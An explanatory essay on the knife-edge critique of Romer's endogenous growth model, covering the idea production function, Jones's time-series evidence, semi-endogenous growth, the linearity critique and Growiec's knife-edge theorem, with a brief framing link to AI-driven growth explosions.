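# The knife-edge critique of Romer's growth model and what it means for an AI-driven explosion

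## The equation for producing new ideas, and Romer's version of it

The knife-edge critique is an objection to a model of economic growth that the American economist Paul Romer published in 1990 and that helped earn him a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. In the model, researchers add to a stock of knowledge, and the stock they inherit makes them more productive. Growth stays steady only if doubling the stock exactly doubles what the same researchers add each year. Growth fades if the effect is a little weaker and accelerates toward infinity if it is a little stronger. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, objected in 1995 that there is no reason the effect must have exactly this strength, and that the data implied it was weaker. The argument was originally about why rich countries keep getting richer at a steady pace. It now bears on artificial intelligence too, because economists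 use the same equation to study whether AI systems that do research could set off an explosion of capability or output.

### Why ideas are unlike other goods

Most inputs to production are rival. If one person uses an hour of a surgeon's time or a barrel of oil, nobody else can use it. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, the discovery that water with the right proportions of salts, minerals and a little sugar will save a child who is dying of diarrhoea. Once somebody has found the recipe, it can save any number of children.

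Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, uses a disk-drive maker to show what this means for production. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. That is 2 million megabytes of storage (Romer's text mistakenly says "trillion"). To double its output, the firm needs another factory and another 100 workers, but not another design. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, two factories and 200 workers would produce 6 million megabytes, so doubling every input would triple output.

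Let F(A, X) be the output that a firm or a country gets from a stock of ideas A and a list X of rival inputs such as workers, machines and land. Copying all the rival inputs doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2·F(A, X). If better ideas raise output, doubling A as well must more than double output: F(2A, 2X) > 2·F(A, X). Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) contrasts a computer with the code of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the code only once.

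Increasing returns also conflict with the textbook account of competition. If a firm pays its workers and the owners of its machines the full value of what each input adds, no revenue remains for whoever designed the drive. Romer's solution was to give inventors patents, which let them charge more than the cost of production and pay for the research with the profit. But rival inventors can still read a patented design and learn from it, so each new design earns its owner an income and also adds to the knowledge that all researchers can use for free. The critique depends on how much that added knowledge helps later researchers. Because ideas are nonrival, any number of researchers can use an old idea, but that doesn't mean it will help them find the next one.

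### The equation term by term

The idea production function puts the question into one line:

Ȧ = δ·L^λ·A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge and Ȧ is the amount researchers add to it per year. L is research effort, most simply the number of researchers. The constant δ sets the overall productivity of research and doesn't affect the argument.

The exponent λ gives the returns to research effort at a given moment. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. But λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time make some of the same discoveries. With λ = 0.5, for example, doubling the flow of new ideas takes four times as many researchers.

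The exponent φ gives the returns to knowledge, and it could plausibly be positive or negative. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) calls the case φ > 0 "standing on shoulders": past discoveries, such as the calculus or the microscope, make today's researchers more productive. It compares the case φ < 0 to fishing in a pond that holds only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Similarly, people may find the most obvious ideas first, leaving harder ones for later. Both effects can operate at once, and φ is the net result. At φ = 0 they cancel, and a researcher produces the same number of new ideas a year regardless of how much is already known.

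It is easy to slip here between the number of new ideas and the growth rate. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

g = Ȧ/A = δ·L^λ·A^(φ−1) = δ·L^λ·A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

If φ = 0.5, doubling the stock of knowledge lets the same researchers produce about 41% more new ideas a year, so past work helps them. But they would have to produce 100% more to keep the stock growing at the same percentage rate, so its growth rate falls by about 29%. The difficulty parameter β measures this effect. It is positive whenever proportional improvements get harder to find, even if the same number of researchers produces more new ideas each year. "Ideas are getting harder to find" can therefore mean φ < 0 or only φ < 1, which is a much weaker claim.

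The size of φ also depends on what counts as a unit of knowledge. In Romer's model, A is the number of designs. In the "quality ladder" models that other economists built soon afterwards, each innovation raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and A is the resulting level of productivity. If productivity equals A^σ, as in Jones's simple version of the model, where σ measures how much a given increase in ideas raises output, then rewriting the equation in terms of productivity turns β into β/σ. A φ of 0.5 on one measure can therefore be 0 on another. But because σ is positive, dividing by it never changes the sign of β, so the choice of measure doesn't affect whether φ is below, at or above 1, which is the comparison that matters for the critique.

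### Romer's case

Romer set both exponents to 1. In the notation used here his equation is

Ȧ = δ·L·A, and so g = δ·L

With φ = 1, the growth rate of knowledge doesn't depend on how much knowledge already exists. A constant number of researchers produces exponential growth indefinitely, at a constant rate proportional to their number. (Romer measures research effort as human capital, roughly years of schooling and training, but the algebra is the same.) Romer compares an engineer of today with an equally educated one of a century ago. Today's engineer is more productive because others have solved many design problems since then, and with φ = 1 that advantage is exactly proportional to the knowledge accumulated.

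The number of researchers has to stay constant for this to work, and Romer's model contains a reason why it does. He fixes the total amount of human capital, which can go to either research or manufacturing. The value of a skilled person's time in manufacturing rises in proportion to the stock of designs, A. With φ = 1, the number of new designs that person could produce in research rises in the same proportion. Neither occupation becomes more attractive relative to the other, so the split between them stays constant.

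Anything that does shift the split, such as a subsidy to research, changes the growth rate permanently. This growth is fully endogenous, because a constant research effort can sustain it and policy can permanently speed it up. If growth were 2% a year, a subsidy that raised research effort by a tenth would raise it to 2.2% in every later year. A subsidy can have such a large, lasting effect only because of the exponent on A.

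Romer wrote that in his model unbounded growth "is more like an assumption than a result". He chose the proportional form partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing. He said that whether they were diminishing, or one day would, was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not resolve. He added that what happens at very large values of A hardly mattered for his purpose, which was to find out what makes growth faster or slower. That is a fair defence of a model built to study subsidies and trade, but a much weaker defence of using the model to say what happens in the very long run.

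Jones (2019) also notes that if the production of new ideas is proportional to A, growth no longer depends on ideas being nonrival. Even if knowledge were rival, so that each worker needed a separate share of it, as with machines, income per person would still grow exponentially, because the equation makes the stock of knowledge grow exponentially however it is used. One can reject φ = 1, which Romer chose for convenience, and still accept nonrivalry, the insight for which he is best known.

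### Three regimes with a fixed research effort

To see what the exponent does by itself, hold L fixed and let φ vary. The growth rate is then a constant times A^(φ−1), so when A grows at rate g, the growth rate itself changes at the proportional rate (φ − 1)·g. The result is simplest in terms of 1/g, which changes by the same amount every year:

1/g(t) = 1/g₀ + (1 − φ)·t

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Solving for the stock of knowledge gives, for any φ other than 1,

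A(t) = A₀·[1 + (1 − φ)·g₀·t]^(1/(1−φ))

Groth, Koch and Steger (2006), in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, derive this formula by requiring the percentage rate at which growth slows to be proportional to the growth rate itself. When the growth rate has halved, its percentage decline per year has halved too. They propose that economists use the resulting family of curves, which includes exponential growth as a limiting case, instead of looking only for exponential paths.

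When φ is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and A follows a power law. The growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero. At φ = 0 the stock rises by the same absolute amount each year. Between 0 and 1 the annual additions get larger, and below 0 they get smaller, though even then A eventually passes any given level. Alwyn Young, another growth theorist, had written in 1998 that without large enough spillovers an economy with a constant population "grinds to a halt", so Groth and colleagues stress that growth continues when research effort is fixed.

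Research effort may not stay fixed, however. Romer noted that if A had a weaker effect on research, skilled people would move into manufacturing as knowledge accumulated, and growth would slow further. Groth and colleagues find something similar for an ideal planner who divides a constant population between research and production. If the planner discounts future generations at any constant positive rate, consumption eventually levels off, but if the planner weighs all generations equally, the share of people in research can settle at a constant level and growth continues indefinitely.

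At φ = 1 the quantity 1/g never changes, and growth is exponential: A(t) = A₀·e^(g₀·t).

When φ is above 1, 1/g falls by a fixed amount each year and reaches zero at a definite date,

t* = 1/((φ − 1)·g₀)

at which A is infinite. This is a finite-time singularity. Nobody takes the infinity as a forecast. It is a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that date, though growth can become very fast before anything does. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derive the same date for the simplest case, in which δ·L^λ equals 1.

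Income per person in the United States has grown at around 2% a year for the past 150 years, according to Jones (2021), so let knowledge start out growing at 2%. Then 1/g₀ is 50. With φ = 0.5, 1/g rises by 0.5 a year and reaches 100 after a century, which means growth of 1%. With φ = 1.5, 1/g falls by 0.5 a year and reaches zero in year 100.

| φ | Growth rate after 50 years | Growth rate after 100 years | Stock of knowledge after 100 years (start = 1) | Later course |
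|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.67% | 3.0 | growth rate falls towards zero |
| 0.5 | 1.33% | 1.0% | 4.0 | growth rate falls towards zero |
| 0.9 | 1.82% | 1.67% | 6.2 | growth rate falls towards zero |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.4 | 2% for ever |
| 1.1 | 2.22% | 2.5% | 9.3 | infinite in year 500 |
| 1.5 | 4.0% | infinite | infinite | – |

In the long run, growth dies away in the row for φ = 0.9 and becomes infinite in the row for φ = 1.1. After twenty years, however, their growth rates are 1.92% and 2.08%. An economist with two decades of data, including a recession or two and the usual measurement errors, would have little hope of telling them apart. Even after a century the gap is less than one percentage point. Whether φ is exactly 1 therefore matters enormously for claims about the indefinite future, but rather little for claims about the next few decades.

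Robert Solow, whose 1956 model was the standard account of growth before Romer's, had made a similar calculation about physical capital. Some growth models of the 1980s assumed that output rises exactly in proportion to capital. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, Solow (1994) raised the exponent from 1 to 1.05, so that 20% more capital yields a bit more than 21% more output, a difference that "might even be empirically undetectable". If a tenth of output is invested and the capital stock is about equal to a year's output, capital starts out growing at 10% a year, and the formula for t* gives infinite output after 200 years. Solow wanted to rule out the reply that the explosion might be a million years off and so of no interest. On his numbers, it would be that far off only if the exponent exceeded 1 by no more than one part in 100,000.

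The date of the singularity in his example also depends on g₀. At a starting rate of 2% instead of 10%, the same exponent of 1.05 would delay it to year 1,000. The faster a technology is already improving, the sooner it would reach the singularity. Jones puts the growth of transistor density on computer chips at about 35% a year between 1971 and 2010. For a technology with that starting rate, φ = 1.1 and constant research effort, t* would be 29 years, compared with 500 years at a starting rate of 2%.

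### Two kinds of explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "growth explosion". In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek adopt the same labels in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the economics literature.

With fixed research effort, the idea production function cannot produce a Type I explosion. Growth slows, holds steady or ends in a Type II singularity, depending on φ. Type I appears when research effort grows. In Romer's case g = δ·L, so if L rises exponentially, the growth rate does too, without reaching infinity in finite time. Aghion and colleagues give a different example, in which machines do all the work of producing goods. Output is then proportional to capital, and if technology also keeps improving, the growth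 rate rises with it.

The labels classify where a path ends up and are a poor guide to speed. Suppose φ = 1, growth starts at 2% a year and research effort doubles every 20 years. After a century the growth rate is 64% a year, yet the path is only Type I. With φ = 1.1 and constant research effort, the path is Type II, but growth has risen only from 2% to 2.5% after a century. Romer avoided explosions in his model by fixing the amount of human capital. Jones's evidence against him was that the number of researchers had been rising for decades while growth had not.

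## Jones's 1995 evidence and his replacement model

Under Romer's equation, a country with five times as many scientists as it had forty years ago should grow five times as fast. Jones (1995) compared this prediction with the historical record in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. In a second paper that year, *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, he changed Romer's equation to fit his findings.

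### Flat growth, more researchers

Jones tested models in which a permanent increase in some quantity, such as investment, schooling or research, permanently raises the growth rate. He reasoned that if the quantity had risen a great deal and growth had not, either the model was wrong or something else had lowered growth by just enough to offset the increase.

Jones first had to show that growth had not risen. He imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% afterwards.

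Growth was less steady in other rich countries. In six of the fourteen Jones examined, average growth was significantly higher after the Second World War than before 1930. Five of the six had suffered badly in the war, and he attributed their fast growth to recovery, which would explain why it later slowed. None of the fourteen had a statistically significant upward trend in growth between 1950 and 1988.

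Jones then applied the test to models in which growth comes from accumulating capital, the kind Solow had criticised. In France, Germany, Britain and the United States, spending on equipment rose from 4–5% of GDP in the early 1950s to more than 7% in the late 1980s, without any lasting rise in growth. He estimated that a permanent increase in the investment rate speeds up growth for eight to ten years at most.

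The mismatch is much larger for research. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States grew from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it grew from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Jones compared these numbers with growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not account for. This is the closest measure in the national accounts to growth in A. Productivity growth had fallen in France and Japan and showed no clear trend in Germany or the United States. When Jones regressed productivity growth on the number of researchers, the estimated long-run effect was zero or negative.

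Research had grown strongly in all four countries, so adding their researchers together to account for ideas crossing borders does not help Romer's model. The model could fit the evidence if δ, the general productivity of research, fell over time for reasons outside the model. But δ would have to fall at exactly the rate at which research effort rises, and Jones dismissed this kind of repair as ad hoc.

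Statistical noise is a more reasonable worry. Annual growth rates vary so much that the 95% confidence interval for the change in average US growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. Growth could therefore have doubled without the test detecting it. But under Romer's equation, a fivefold increase in researchers would raise growth from 1.8% to 9%, which the test would easily have detected.

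### What the numbers imply for φ

In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones extended the comparison to 1993 and combined research effort in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States into one index. The index rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993, while US income per person kept growing at about 1.8% a year, as it had since 1870. In Romer's model, an eightfold rise would have increased growth from 1.8% to more than 14% a year.

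These figures give a rough value for φ. Suppose that knowledge doubled while research effort rose eightfold. The growth rate is δ·L^λ·A^(−(1−φ)), so it stays the same only if the rise in L^λ exactly cancels the rise in A^(1−φ):

8^λ = 2^(1−φ), and since 8 = 2³, 1 − φ = 3λ

In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) estimated that research effort in the five countries grew 4.83% a year between 1950 and 1993, while US productivity grew 1.46% a year. At those rates, over 43 years, research effort grows by a factor of 8.0 and productivity roughly doubles, growing by a factor of 1.9. The ratio of the two rates is 3.3, so 1 − φ is about 3.3λ.

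If researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), φ is therefore about −2, and each researcher finds fewer new ideas a year as knowledge accumulates. If λ is 0.5, φ is about −0.5, and φ is positive only if λ is below about a third. The aggregate data determine only the ratio of 1 − φ to λ, so economists who agree about the data can report quite different values of φ.

Romer's value of φ = 1 would require λ to be zero. Extra researchers would then produce no extra ideas, and the research subsidies that Romer's model was built to study would achieve nothing.

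The table below gives the growth rate that the idea production function implies for 1993, assuming productivity growth was 1.46% in 1950 and research effort grew 4.83% a year.

| φ | Implied growth in 1993 if λ = 1 | Implied growth in 1993 if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.6% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| 0 | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| −1 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| −2 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

With a fixed number of researchers, twenty years of data could not have distinguished φ = 0.9 from φ = 1.1. The post-war rise in research makes the test much more powerful, because any φ near 1 implies a large acceleration that did not happen. The evidence therefore counts against all values near 1, and a model with φ = 0.9 fits almost as badly as Romer's. The evidence is much less informative about lower values of φ. If λ = 0.5, φ = 0 implies growth of 2.0% in 1993, which is hard to distinguish from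 1.46% in noisy data.

A defender of φ = 1 could still argue that λ is very small. At λ = 0.1, growth would have risen only from 1.46% to 1.8%, which is well within the noise. But the defender would then have to accept that eight times as many researchers speed up discovery by less than a quarter.

The count of researchers is also uncertain. The official American definition covers science and engineering and generally requires the equivalent of a four-year degree, so, as Jones points out, it probably missed the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. Research has also become more formal, so some of the measured increase may be work that people already did under other job titles. But the conclusion that φ is below 1 does not depend on the full eightfold rise. Employment in the five countries grew by 1.2% a year. If the share of workers doing research had stayed constant, research effort would still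 have grown at that rate, and constant productivity growth of 1.46% would imply that 1 − φ is about 0.8λ. With λ = 1, φ would be about 0.2, well above −2 but still well below 1.

If productivity growth did slow after about 1970 while research expanded, however, returns to knowledge must be even lower. Jones's statistical estimates of 1 − φ range from 3λ to 20λ, with the high end applying if the slowdown was real and λ is small. Using aggregate US data going back to the 1930s, Jones later estimated 1 − φ at about 3 for λ = 1, though estimates for particular technologies vary widely.

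### Semi-endogenous growth

In Jones's replacement model, as in Romer's, firms do research for profit and their discoveries produce growth. Jones changes only the exponent on A, from exactly 1 to any value below 1.

Let n be the growth rate of research effort L, and start from the growth rate of knowledge:

g = δ·L^λ·A^(−(1−φ))

Next, ask how fast g itself changes. The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, each multiplied by its exponent. δ is constant, L grows at n and A grows at g, so

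ġ/g = λn − (1 − φ)·g

The first term is the push from additional researchers, and the second is the drag from ideas getting harder to find. The drag is stronger when knowledge is growing quickly, because researchers are then using up the easier discoveries faster. If g is high, the drag wins and growth slows. If g is low, the push wins and growth speeds up. It settles where the two are equal:

g* = λn/(1 − φ)

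If λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and n = 1%, growth settles at 1%/0.5 = 2% a year and stays there as long as research effort keeps growing by 1% a year. Research effort then doubles about every 70 years, and knowledge quadruples in the same time. If the number of researchers were fixed instead, growth that started at 2% would fall to 1% after a century.

When φ = 1, the second term disappears and growth accelerates for as long as research effort grows. When φ is above 1, the second term becomes positive and adds to the acceleration. The formula for g* therefore applies to every value of φ below 1, but not to 1 or above. Within that range, a small change in φ changes growth only slightly unless φ is already close to 1.

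It can take a long time for growth to settle. In terms of 1/g, the path is

1/g(t) = 1/g* + (1/g₀ − 1/g*)·e^(−λnt)

In the example, the gap closes at only 1% a year, so an economy that starts growing at 4% still grows at 2.9% after fifty years and 2.5% after a hundred. The long-run rate can therefore be a poor guide to growth over a lifetime.

This kind of growth is semi-endogenous. It comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on λ, φ and n, which policy has few obvious ways to change. The share of workers who do research can rise for a while, but it can't exceed 100%. Eventually research effort can grow no faster than the population, so n becomes the rate of population growth.

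Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus had both already derived the link with population in the 1960s, from models in which any number of people can use the same idea. Nordhaus called the link a "peculiar result". Phelps soon decided it was true, and wrote in 1968 that he would not go back and halve the population of the past, for fear of losing Mozart.

### Strong and weak scale effects

If population growth sets the pace, a larger population must matter somehow, and the two models disagree about how. In Romer's model twice as many people, with the same share of them in research, means twice the growth rate. This is a strong scale effect. In Jones's model it means a higher level of income but the same long-run growth rate, which is a weak scale effect. Rearranging the equation for g gives the stock of knowledge once growth has settled:

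A = (δ/g*)^(1/(1−φ))·L^(λ/(1−φ))

If λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, doubling L quadruples A. If 1 − φ = 3λ, as the post-war figures suggest, doubling L raises A by only 26%.

The weak effect follows almost directly from nonrivalry, since more people find more ideas for everyone to use. The population that matters is that of all the countries that exchange ideas. Luxembourg could be rich for most of the twentieth century while the far more populous China and India were poor, because it used ideas from other countries.

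Regions that were cut off from one another allow a cleaner comparison. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones describes such a comparison by the economist Michael Kremer. When the last ice age ended, around 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated five inhabited areas: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island off the Tasmanian coast. All of them probably started with similar hunter-gatherer technology. By 1500, their technologies ranked in exactly the same order as their initial populations. Eurasia had ocean-going ships and the Americas had cities, while the people of Flinders Island, who had probably numbered fewer than 500, had died out. However, five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than population.

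Modern statistical studies have to correct for trade and institutions, and their results are mixed. Alcala and Ciccone, who report the most favourable result that Jones cites, find that a 10% larger workforce is associated with about 2% higher output per worker in the long run. Hall and Jones found an effect a quarter as large and could not distinguish it from zero. None of these estimates measures λ/(1−φ) directly, because ideas flow between the countries being compared.

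Growth accelerated over thousands of years as the population grew. This is sometimes taken as a point in Romer's favour, but Jones (1998), in *Growth*, notes that Kremer found the same history to be consistent with φ below 1. For most of that time a larger population produced more ideas, which allowed the population to grow faster still. The number of potential inventors therefore grew at an increasing rate, n, and a rising n makes growth accelerate even when returns to knowledge are low.

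### What a research subsidy achieves

In Jones's model, with λ = 1, a subsidy that raises research effort by a tenth lifts growth from 2% to 2.2%, as it does in Romer's, but only at first. The faster flow of discoveries then makes further ones harder to find, and growth drifts back towards 2%. The level of knowledge stays permanently higher than it would have been without the subsidy. If φ = 0.5, it ends up 21% higher (1.1² = 1.21).

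| Years after the subsidy | Gain in knowledge, φ = 1 | Gain in knowledge, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 8% |
| 100 | 22% | 13% |
| 200 | 49% | 18% |
| Limit | unlimited | 21% |

For the first fifty years, the two models give nearly the same results. Jones wrote that the economics of φ = 0.95 and φ = 1 cannot be very different. The difference is larger if φ is as low as the post-war data suggest. With 1 − φ = 3λ, the same subsidy can never raise knowledge by more than about 3%.

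Policy invariance is the result that policy cannot change the long-run growth rate. It disappointed many economists, because the main attraction of the new growth theory had been that policy could have lasting effects. In *Time Series Tests*, Jones argued that nothing in a century of American history seemed to have changed the growth rate permanently, so the evidence may support a model in which ordinary policies can't do so.

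The result has exceptions. Policy can change n by affecting how many children people have. A research subsidy would even lower long-run growth if it led people to spend more time on research and have fewer children. Jones also mentions a model by Guido Cozzi in which research can go in several directions, some with larger spillovers to later researchers than others. A government could raise φ, and so the long-run growth rate, by steering research towards the fields with larger spillovers.

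### Where post-war growth came from

If long-run growth depends on population, it is tempting to conclude that population growth produced the growth of the past century. Jones found that it produced less than a fifth of it. He split the growth of US output per hour from 1950 to 1993, which averaged 2.0% a year, into parts:

| Source | What changed, 1950–1993 | Percentage points a year | Share of growth |
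|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Average attainment rose from about 8.5 to 12.5 years | 0.63 | 32% |
| Research intensity | Share of workers in research rose more than fourfold in the five countries | 0.97 | 49% |
| Workforce growth | Employment in the five countries grew 1.2% a year | 0.32 | 16% |
| Other | More capital relative to output, slightly fewer workers making goods | 0.08 | 3% |

For schooling, Jones used the finding from labour economics that one more year of education raises a worker's output by about 7%. For research, he multiplied the growth of research intensity, 3.6% a year, by λ/(1−φ). He applied the same multiplier to the growth of the workforce.

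He chose that multiplier, 0.268, so that the parts add up to total growth, which means that research is credited with whatever schooling and capital do not explain. The accounting therefore shows how growth divides up if the model is correct, but it is not independent evidence for the model. Still, 0.268 lies within the range Jones estimated separately, and his result survives rougher assumptions, which is some reassurance. Schooling and research intensity would still account for at least 60% if a quarter of growth came from causes outside the model, and for 75% if research intensity grew half as fast as measured.

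Schooling and research intensity together account for about 80% of growth, but neither can rise forever, because people can't spend their whole lives in school and the whole workforce can't do research. Once both level off, only the contribution from workforce growth remains, which is 0.268 × 1.2%, or about 0.3% a year.

Jones uses an imaginary economy in Solow's model to explain how growth could hold steady for decades even if four-fifths of it came from temporary causes. In that model, a higher investment rate raises growth only temporarily. But if the investment rate rises every year, the boosts overlap, and growth can hold steady above its long-run rate until the increases stop. Rising research intensity works the same way. Research effort in the five countries was growing by 4.8% a year, and with n set to that rate, the formula λn/(1−φ) gives productivity growth close to the observed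 rate. Productivity would keep growing at that rate indefinitely if research effort could keep growing four times as fast as the workforce.

The slowdown could be a long way off. Fewer than 1% of workers in the five countries do research, according to official figures, so the share has a lot of room to rise. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, a 2014 paper by John Fernald and Jones, attributed up to 75% of the previous fifty years' growth to such temporary sources, according to Jones's summary on his web page *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. Fernald and Jones also expected the rise of China and India to keep the number of the world's researchers growing quickly for decades. One temporary source has also replaced another before. Much of American growth in the nineteenth century came from a rising rate of investment in physical capital. When that rise ended, schooling and research took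 over and growth did not fall.

Jones also calculated what would happen if research intensity stopped rising. In a middle case, with λ = 0.5 and λ/(1−φ) = 0.2, productivity growth would fall halfway from 1.46% to its long-run rate in about 26 years. Other plausible parameter values give times from 3 to 82 years.

### When the population stops growing

If the population and the share of people in research are both constant, n is zero and so is the long-run growth rate. Growth then declines along the power-law path for a fixed research effort. Starting from 1.46%, it would be 0.84% after a century if φ = 0.5, and about 0.25% if φ = −2.3.

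A shrinking population is worse. Women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones considered what would happen if that became permanently true of the whole world. He reports that in standard models of growth through ideas, living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

This follows from the idea production function. If research effort shrinks by a constant percentage every year, all future research adds up to a finite amount, and knowledge approaches a ceiling. Suppose λ = 1, knowledge initially grows at 2% a year and research effort falls by 1% a year. The ceiling is then less than twice the starting level of knowledge if φ = −2, and four times that level if φ = 0.5. Even with Romer's φ = 1, it is only about 7.4 times the starting level.

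## Is exponential growth always a knife-edge case?

Groth (2010), in *A review of innovation-based growth models*, distinguishes two objections that Jones made to Romer's model. The first is that the historical record contradicts the model. The second is that the model isn't robust, meaning that a tiny change in one parameter overturns its conclusions. The second objection doesn't depend on data. Even if growth had risen in step with the number of researchers, one could still ask why an exponent that might take any value should equal exactly 1.

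This a priori objection also counts against Jones's own model. His formula for long-run growth works for any φ below 1, but it gives a steady rate only if the number of researchers grows by a constant percentage forever.

### The linearity critique

A quantity X grows exponentially when the amount added each year is a fixed proportion of X:

Ẋ = constant × X

Jones points out that every model of steady exponential growth contains an equation of this form. The models differ in what X stands for and what determines the constant. Growth fades if the exponent on X is slightly below 1 and explodes if it is slightly above 1. Economists call this the linearity critique.

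The linear equation can be hard to spot. In a model with several growing quantities, the exponents in the separate equations can combine to make the whole system linear, even when no single equation looks linear. The equation also only needs to be linear in the limit, as the quantities become large.

The worry is older than Romer's model. Economists built several models of endogenous growth in the 1960s, and Jones cites Joseph Stiglitz and Edmund Cannon, who later wrote that the knife-edge was one reason those models did not catch on. Solow's 1956 model has the same problem. Without technical progress, its equation for capital is less than linear and growth in income per person stops. The usual remedy is to add technology that improves at a constant rate, Ȧ = g·A, which is also a linear equation and is assumed rather than explained.

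### Four places to put the linearity

Jones responded by asking which linear equation is easiest to believe. He compared four and, for each, asked whether doubling the stock would also double the yearly addition to it if people's decisions stayed the same.

| What grows | Equation | Decision held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capital, K | K̇ = s·K^φ | share of output invested, s |
| Skill per person, h | ḣ = u·h^φ | time spent learning, u |
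| Ideas, A | Ȧ = L·A^φ | number of researchers, L |
| Population, N | Ṅ = (b − d)·N^φ | birth rate b and death rate d |

For physical capital, φ measures how strongly output responds to more machines. If firms' investments have no side effects on one another, φ equals capital's share of national income, which is about a third. Some economists count skills as capital, which raises φ, but it still equals 1 only if spillovers between firms are large and exactly the right size.

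The equation for skill comes from a 1988 model by Robert Lucas. Jones imagines somebody who studies ten hours a week forever. A natural guess is that those hours add about as much skill for an expert as for a beginner, which would make φ zero. Wage studies find that each extra year of schooling raises pay by a roughly constant percentage. This seems to contradict the guess, but Mark Bils and Peter Klenow explain the pattern by the time spent studying, in an equation that does not fix the value of φ.

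Jones finds little intuition or evidence for an exponent of exactly 1 in the production of ideas. Past discoveries may help researchers or leave them with harder problems, but neither effect is a reason to expect the output of new ideas to be strictly proportional to the existing stock.

Population is different because, in Jones's words, "people reproduce in proportion to their number". If twice as many people behave in the same way, they have twice as many children. Jones calls population the least objectionable place for a linear equation, and adds that a model with φ below 1 for ideas needs no other linear equation. Given the population growth that actually occurred, such a model can produce sustained exponential growth in income.

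The argument from copying is good. Two identical towns have twice as many births as one, just as two identical factories make twice as many disk drives. But nobody has an equally simple reason why doubling knowledge should make each researcher exactly twice as productive.

### Growiec's theorem

The economist Jakub Growiec formalized Jones's observation in *Beyond the Linearity Critique* (2007), proving that a wide class of models can't produce steady exponential growth without a knife-edge condition. His *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (2010) extended the result to almost any smooth growth pattern that an economist specifies in advance.

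He defines a knife-edge condition as a restriction on parameters for which the set of permitted values has an "empty interior", meaning that from any point in the set, some arbitrarily small change takes you out of it. The condition φ = 1 qualifies, since 1.000001 violates it. φ < 1 does not, because from 0.9 you can move a little in either direction and stay below 1. A condition that ties two parameters together, such as φ + λ = 1, also qualifies, even though each parameter can take many values.

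The 2010 proof is short:

1. Write the model as an equation F = 0 that links the growing quantities to their rates of change. For simple exponential growth, F = Ẋ − g·X.
2. Choose the growth pattern. Together with the starting values, it picks out a single path for X.
3. If the model produces that path, F equals zero at every moment along it.
4. Add a tiny number ε to F. Along the same path the new expression equals ε instead of zero, so the path no longer solves the model.
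5. Since ε can be as small as you like, every model that produces the path has neighbours that do not.

This proves less than it seems to. In the simple case, adding ε changes the equation to Ẋ = g·X − ε. The growth rate becomes g − ε/X, which approaches g as X grows, so growth is no longer exactly exponential but gets closer to it over time.

Other changes do a great deal of harm, and Growiec proves this separately. Take any model in which some quantity grows without limit but never becomes infinite at a finite date. He shows that one can always find an extra term, however small its coefficient, that makes the quantity explode when the coefficient is positive and keeps it bounded when the coefficient is negative. For exponential growth, a term in X² is enough:

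Ẋ = g·X + c·X²

Suppose X starts at 1, g is 2% and c is a thousandth of g, so that growth begins at 2.002% instead of 2%. X becomes infinite after about 345 years. If c is negative and equally small, X levels off at 1,000 times its starting value and reaches half that level after about 345 years. After a century, though, both paths are within 0.7% of the exponential one.

Growth patterns more general than the exponential also depend on knife-edge conditions, because each frees one parameter but leaves an exact condition somewhere else. Groth and colleagues recommended their power-law paths partly because these seemed to remove an arbitrary knife-edge, but the paths still require the percentage slowdown in growth to stay exactly proportional to growth itself. Growiec breaks this pattern by adding depreciation. If φ is below 1, research effort is constant and a fixed fraction of knowledge becomes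 obsolete each year, then knowledge stops growing at a finite level, however small that fraction is. He also finds exact conditions behind S-shaped (logistic) and double-exponential growth.

### Can a knife-edge count against a model?

Growiec suggests three ways to read his result but offers no formal way to choose between them. Economists could study only finite periods, since the worst divergence appears in the very long run. They could stop using knife-edges to criticise models, since no model of a regular growth pattern can avoid them. Or they could conclude that all models built to reproduce large-scale patterns are flawed, and start again from data on individual firms and people.

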